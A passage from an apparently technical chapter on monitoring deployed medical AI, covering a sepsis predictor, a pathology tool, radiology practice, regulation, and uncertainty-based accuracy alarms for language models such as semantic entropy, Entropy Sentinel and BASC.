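Shashikumar and colleagues suggested using the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases as a trigger for updating the model. This would be an alarm for unfamiliar inputs, and like other such alarms, it could go off when performance hasn't fallen. For example, if a hospital started ordering fewer blood tests, the share could rise without the remaining predictions getting worse.

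COMPOSER went into use in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health in December 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, reported that 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital over the next five months, compared with 11.4% expected from earlier trends. The before-and-after study was not randomised and did not test whether withholding predictions contributed to the result.

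The hospitals monitor COMPOSER with a dashboard that needs no labels. It shows whether the median of each input stays within limits based on the training data. Every two weeks, staff also use labels to check the model's recall and precision. A plan agreed in advance requires retraining if performance falls below set limits, but this had not happened by the time of the report. The study therefore gives no evidence of how well the monitoring would detect a real failure.

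Checking the model against labels can also overstate its precision, because its alerts can affect the labels. The study's definition of sepsis requires a blood culture and several days of antibiotics, along with signs of organ damage. If an alert leads staff to order the culture and antibiotics, it can help the patient meet that definition.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of COMPOSER that still rejects unfamiliar records. When the risk score falls in an uncertain range, a language model considers other conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms.

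### A pathology tool in routine use

Geneva University Hospitals monitor both the inputs and the outputs of HPyloriDet, a tool that looks for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* on stained slides of stomach tissue. In *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology*, Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) report that the tool has been in validated clinical use since March 2025 and analyses about 100 slides a week.

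Software checks the input slides for problems such as scanning artefacts and unusual staining. The hospital also tracks the ratio of positive to negative predictions and the distribution of scores within each group. Tracking the groups separately has the same advantage as MOVAL's separate correction for each predicted class.

Janowczyk and colleagues do not report how often these signals have led to an alarm or whether they have followed a rise in error. The number of slides limits how quickly the hospital could detect a change. In a validation survey, 33 of 172 slides (19%) were positive. At that rate, the number of positives in a week of 100 slides would normally vary between about 11 and 27, so a moderate change would take several weeks to show up.

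Every quarter, staff also check the tool's results on four representative slides for each scanner model, and they repeat the check after events such as a scanner software update. The check can reveal a serious scanner fault, but it is a weak test of accuracy. If the tool started getting one slide in five wrong, it would still get all four slides in a random sample right 41% of the time.

When a signal changes, Janowczyk and colleagues advise checking staining, scanning and data handling first, since a fixed version of the software doesn't change by itself. Correcting the cause in those steps also avoids the new validation that modifying the tool would require.

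### What radiologists check and what regulators require

Monitoring of this kind still seems uncommon. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe between April and June 2024. Most of their AI projects were not yet in full clinical use. The usual way to monitor a program was to compare its answers with radiologists' reports by hand, some time afterwards. Automated or statistical methods were much less common. The radiologists' main difficulties were a lack of resources and uncertainty about how to monitor so many different programs.

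Chow and colleagues chose people with experience of AI or an interest in it, so ordinary departments may do even less. If radiologists see the program's answer before they write the report, comparing the answer with the report also has the problem seen among the readers in Luis and colleagues' study.

In the EU, the AI Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk if they need a third-party assessment before sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) lists post-market monitoring and logging among the obligations for these devices, in addition to the surveillance that medical device law already requires. A 2026 regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where medical device law gives equivalent protection. In the United States, the FDA sets post-market surveillance requirements for manufacturers and, according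 to the Stanford preprint, has proposed continuous monitoring throughout a device's life. Chow and colleagues found that published standards often leave out the practical details of monitoring AI in a working radiology department, so hospitals and vendors largely have to choose the signals and alarm thresholds themselves.

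## Alarms for language models

Suppose the hospital also uses a language model to answer staff questions about drugs. The X-ray classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, but a language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. None of the numbers it computes is the probability that the answer is right. The same answer can also be worded in many ways. For some tasks, such as drafting a letter to a patient, quality is a matter of judgement because no answer is simply correct.

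### Scores from token probabilities

At each step, the model uses a softmax to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the tokens so far. Adding the logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole response. This sum penalises length. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a total probability of 0.36, about the same as a 20-token answer in which every token has 0.95. Researchers therefore often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.71 for the first answer and 0.95 for the second. Both versions measure how likely the wording is, not how likely the answer is to be true.

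Entropy along the response is the predictive entropy of the next token at each step (in nats throughout this chapter). It takes account of the tokens the model didn't choose as well as the one it did. If a model were almost certain of every token except the name of a drug, the mean entropy would be low but the maximum would be high.

In *LogitScope*, Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026) reversed the word order of the preamble to the US Declaration of Independence, and a very small model's mean entropy rose from 1.70 to 6.33. They suggest watching for sudden shifts in mean entropy in production, but they did not test whether such shifts coincide with errors. They also warn that low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

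Stated confidence is the number a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. Collecting it requires no access to the model's probabilities, but Ferdous's test on food photographs showed that it can change very little when accuracy collapses.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution of answers across these groups.

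One example is the question of what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12D. The table shows three possible sets of ten answers, each worded differently.

| Answers meaning G12C | Answers meaning G12D | Entropy of exact wordings | Semantic entropy | Share of pairs that agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 | 1.00 |
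| 6 | 4 | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 10 | 2.30 | 0 | 1.00 |

The entropy of exact wordings is the same in every row. Semantic entropy identifies the second row, where the model is guessing, but doesn't distinguish the first row from the third, where the model is wrong every time.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of task and model, using LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models. With ten answers per question, it separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. A classifier trained on the model's internal features reached 0.687, and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. A version of semantic entropy that only counts the answers in each group, as in the table, worked about as well as the standard version, which also uses token probabilities.

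The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different answers and wrongly signalled uncertainty. Long texts need an extra stage because two good biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split the text into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions.

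These tests graded single answers, so they don't show how well the average semantic entropy over a week's questions would track a change in the error rate.

### Entropy Sentinel

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, estimate accuracy for a whole domain, and they need only one response per question:

1. At each step of a response, take the 20 most likely tokens and compute the entropy from their probabilities.
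2. Summarise the response in up to 17 numbers, such as the mean, maximum and sum of the entropies and the average token log-probability.
3. Train a small classifier on labelled responses to predict from these numbers whether a response is correct.
4. Average the predicted probabilities over all responses in an unlabelled domain.

If a trained classifier gives five responses probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 of being correct, the estimated accuracy is their average, 0.70. This is the average confidence method applied to the classifier's probabilities, so the estimate depends on the classifier staying calibrated in the new domain.

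The main test used ten benchmarks of mathematics and science questions and nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained the classifier on each of the 385 possible sets of one to four benchmarks, and each time estimated accuracy on the remaining benchmarks. They also chose two training sets in advance as examples of what an operator might use. One combined easy questions (GSM8K) with very hard ones (OlympiadBench), and the other used two benchmarks of medium difficulty.

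A second test used real users' prompts from WildBench, a collection with 11 categories of task, many without a single correct answer. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the responses from 1 to 10. The classifier, now predicting a score, was trained on ten categories and tested on the eleventh.

| Model | Mean error in estimated accuracy, easy and hard training set | Correlation with accuracy, same training set | Mean error, middling training set | Correlation with the judge's scores, WildBench |
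| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.12 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

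The correlations on mathematics and science are high, but only Phi-3.5-mini has a mean error below the hospital's tolerance of 0.05, and only with the better training set. High correlations are also easier to get on these benchmarks than in deployment, because the benchmarks range from school arithmetic to olympiad problems, while an operator would usually want to detect a much smaller difference.

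### Where Entropy Sentinel failed

The choice of training questions mattered most. With a single training benchmark, the median error was between 0.20 and 0.27, depending on the model, and with four it was between 0.06 and 0.16. Training sets made up only of hard benchmarks did worst, because they gave the classifier few examples of correct responses. The type of classifier and the number of features made little difference.

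ATC, a simpler thresholding method from Garg and colleagues, often did better than the trained classifier. It had a median error of 0.08 over all training sets when applied to the highest entropy in each response, compared with 0.13 for the classifier. The two tied at 0.09 with the easy and hard training set. ATC needs labels of right and wrong, so it can't learn from a judge's graded scores.

How well the signal worked also depended on the model, and nobody has explained why. On the MATH benchmark, maximum entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.92 for Qwen3 4B but only 0.54 for the larger Qwen3 8B. For GPT-OSS 20B on GSM8K, a random wrong answer had a higher average token log-probability than a random right one about two times in three, the reverse of what a useful confidence score would show.

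On WildBench, the estimates clearly correlated with the judge's scores for only four of the nine models. Ministral 3 3B had one of the best results on mathematics and science but a slightly negative correlation on WildBench. The method's success on questions with checkable answers is therefore poor evidence that it will work on open-ended ones. The best features also differed. The sum of the entropies was among the strongest signals on the benchmarks, but for Phi-3.5-mini it was almost useless on WildBench, where the mean worked well.

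Even the four good results are not enough for an alarm. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro adjusted each prediction for the average of its training categories, so the correlations measure differences between categories rather than the level of quality. The judge's scores also only approximate quality, and a classifier trained on a biased judge's scores will learn the bias.

New instructions in the prompt, a different answer format or a different sampling temperature (which controls how randomly tokens are chosen) can all shift the entropies and cause false alarms, even when accuracy hasn't changed. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recommend retraining the classifier after any such change.

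### Calibrating reasoning models by agreement

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, which makes repeated sampling expensive. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use agreement to calibrate a cheaper score in advance. Their method, BASC, needs no labels:

1. Generate two answers to each of several hundred questions and record whether they agree.
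2. Compute a score for the first answer. This can be its average token probability, or the output of a small model trained on separate questions to predict agreement from the reasoning model's internal features.
3. Fit a rising step function that converts the score into the share of pairs that agree.
4. In deployment, generate one answer, compute its score and read its confidence off the step function.

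If the two answers to each question agree for 60 of 100 questions with scores near 0.8, a later answer with that score gets a confidence of 0.60. One pair is weak evidence about a single question, but pooling the pairs gives the average agreement at each score.

The table gives expected calibration error for nine reasoning models on mathematics and, for six of them, on general question answering. "Other dataset" means the calibration questions came from a different benchmark than the test questions. "Other languages" means, for example, calibrating on mathematics problems in Romance languages and testing on problems in the remaining languages.

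| Source of confidence | Mathematics, same dataset | Mathematics, other dataset | Mathematics, other languages | Question answering, same dataset | Question answering, other dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.135 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.175 | 0.401 | 0.398 |
| BASC on token probability | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.081 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
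| BASC with a trained score | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 extra answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

BASC greatly improves calibration when the questions stay the same. When the mathematics dataset changes, calibrating token probability gives worse results than not calibrating it, much as temperature scaling did in severe low light. The trained score does better, but its error of 0.157 on a new question-answering dataset is still three times the hospital's tolerance. Stated confidence did badly even though Zollo and colleagues used the best of ten prompts for eliciting it.

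BASC needs no labels, so an operator could refit it on the current week's questions. The average confidence on those questions would then equal the share of pairs that agree, because fitting the step function preserves the average. An alarm based on this average would therefore track the agreement rate and have the same weakness as the disagreement rate between two classifiers.

### Consistent errors and changes in training

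The bottom row of the table shows how far agreement can be from accuracy. Even with 100 extra answers per question, the calibration error on question answering was about 0.14, so sampling more answers won't remove it. Zollo and colleagues prove that BASC's confidence comes to match agreement as the number of calibration questions grows, but they don't prove that it comes to match correctness. Concept shift is as hard to detect in language models as in the X-ray classifier. If the recommended dose of a drug changes after the model's training, the model may keep giving the old dose with the same entropy and agreement as before.

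Further training can also distort token probabilities. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on multiple-choice questions, along with two image classifiers, and found that calibration error was lowest early in fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. An updated model can therefore become more confident without becoming much more accurate. Because this could hide a later fall in confidence, operators need to rerun their reference questions after every update.

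### What providers expose

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can record every token probability. With a commercial model, access to these probabilities depends on the provider. OpenAI's reference page *Create a model response* lists log-probabilities as an optional output, but an October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the request for them unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow that setting, so a hospital that wanted log-probabilities from this family would have to use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off.

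Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests that had worked suddenly returned an error. In another thread on the same forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a reply to J_Kvt posted before Gemini 4 confirmed that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". Anthropic accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but in September 2025 its documentation listed the log-probability field as ignored.

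An alarm built on token probabilities can therefore suddenly lose its input, and Entropy Sentinel can't run on several leading models. Agreement needs only the text of the answers. BASC can also work from text alone if a small open model turns the question and answer into features. This version had almost the same calibration error as the original.

The hospital can use two answers per question for an alarm, instead of ten. If it asks the model 1,000 questions twice and 80% of the pairs of answers agree, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 1.3 percentage points, so a fall of 5 points would be clear.

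### No test on live traffic yet

No published study seems to have tracked an entropy or agreement alarm on live traffic to see whether it went off when errors rose. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used real prompts from WildBench, but they compared categories and did not follow a stream over time. The question-answering test by Zhang and colleagues was a simulation and used some true labels.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) provides the theory for an alarm for language models. It treats monitoring as detecting a change point, with the usual trade-off between false alarms and delay, and adds that operators may have to suspend old calibration guarantees once they detect a change. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review, includes the quality of generated text and retrieved documents and agents' success at tasks among the properties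 that operators monitor. A single entropy score is unlikely to track all of these.

Until someone runs a live test, an operator can substitute a mix of benchmarks in changing proportions, but this can make an alarm look better than it is. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly. If the share of hard questions rises from 10% to 30%, accuracy falls from 84% to 72%. An alarm could detect this just by recognising hard questions, and still miss a fall in accuracy on questions that look the same as before. The mix also leaves out much of what changes in real use, such as new prompt templates, follow-up questions and facts that have gone out of date. The hospital would do better to run the alarm silently on its own traffic for a few months and have pharmacists check a random sample of answers each week.
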